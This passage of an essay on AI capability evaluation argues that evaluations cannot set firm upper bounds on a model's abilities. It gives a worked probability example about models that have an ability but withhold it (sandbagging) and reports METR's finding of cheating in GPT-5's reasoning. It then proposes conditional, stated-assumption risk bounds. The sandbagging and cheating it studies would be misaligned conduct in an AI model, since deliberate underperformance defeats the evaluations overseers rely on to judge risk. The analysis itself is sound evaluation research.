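Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, mainly because testers may not find the best way to draw an ability out. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that the problem would remain even if testers could put in unlimited effort, because there are limits to what anyone can conclude from a model's answers.

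Mahran analyses a basic ability, telling two inputs apart, which a model needs for any task that depends on the difference. Some sets of answers can prove that a model makes the distinction, but none can prove that it doesn't unless the evaluator assumes the model is cooperating. More elicitation doesn't remove the need for that assumption.

The same conclusion follows from ordinary probability. Before a test, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that the model lacks an ability, a 30% chance that it has the ability and will use it, and a 10% chance that it has the ability and won't. A model that has the ability and uses it would fail this test only 5% of the time. In the other two cases, it always fails. After a failure, the probabilities are

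| Possibility | Before the test | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | 60% | 84% |
| It has the ability and uses it | 30% | 2% |
| It has the ability and doesn't use it | 10% | 14% |

The failure almost rules out the possibility that the model has the ability and uses it. But the model is still six times as likely to lack the ability as to have it and not use it, the same ratio as before the test. A harder test or a hundred more failures wouldn't change that ratio, so the evaluator needs a different kind of evidence.

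Mahran's result concerns what a model's answers can prove in principle, so it doesn't imply that current models are holding back. It treats every pattern of answers as available to the model, whether or not the model could work out how to produce it. It also covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient.

METR collected other evidence when it evaluated GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the measurements might be misleading increased METR's confidence. METR says this approach will need considerable work as models become more capable.

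An evaluator can also check whether the result fits the trend from earlier models, and whether the model does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as it normally would. Training the model further on related tasks is informative if that training would reward better performance. Inspecting the model's internal workings may also help, although Mahran shows that an inspection method can't prove that an ability is absent if the method treats different internal states as the same.

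Evidence that a model is doing its best is useful only to the extent that it would look different if the model weren't. Suppose a review of the model's reasoning finds nothing suspicious, and this result is five times as likely if the model is cooperating as if it is not. In the example, the chance that the model has the ability but doesn't use it then falls from 14% to about 3%. Several independent checks could lower it further, but a developer's answers and a review of records the same developer supplied are not fully independent.

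This premise can be weaker for human misuse, because an ability that neither the testers nor the stated actor can elicit does no harm for the moment. But a developer worried about a model acting on its own needs evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

### The conditional bound

An evaluator can't defend the claim that a model will never exceed a given level, but a claim limited to named actors, routes, budgets and dates is easier to defend. For example, an evaluator might write that until 1 September, a group of up to six specialists with up to $1 million will not be able to use this model to break into a defended company network through flaws in the network's software. The claim would assume that no new technique more than quadruples the model's time horizon and that the model performed as well as it could in the tests.

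Someone who disagrees can point to the part of the argument they doubt. A police force might know of a group with $5 million. A security researcher might expect intruders to get in by deceiving employees instead. Both can accept the test result and still ask for another test, because the evaluator has claimed nothing about richer groups or other routes.

METR made a claim of this kind in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It mainly tried to put an upper bound on the risk from development beyond that model over the next six months, assuming no break in the trend. METR had earlier judged that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to make the risks it was studying possible unless the trend broke dramatically.

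A condition like "no break in the trend" should include a number, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace counts as a break. For example, an evaluator could say in advance that the claim no longer holds if any new model exceeds the forecast by more than one doubling. Whether a model did its best is harder to monitor, so the evaluator should state the evidence that it did and what new finding would reopen the question.

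Readers also have to remember that the conditions may fail. If $K$ means that all of them hold, then

$$P(\text{exceeds the level}) \le P(\text{exceeds the level} \mid K) + P(\text{not } K).$$

Suppose the evaluator estimates a 2% chance of exceeding the level while the conditions hold, and a 10% chance that at least one of them fails before the end date. The overall chance could then be as high as 12%, so a developer who publishes only the 2% may be leaving out most of the risk.
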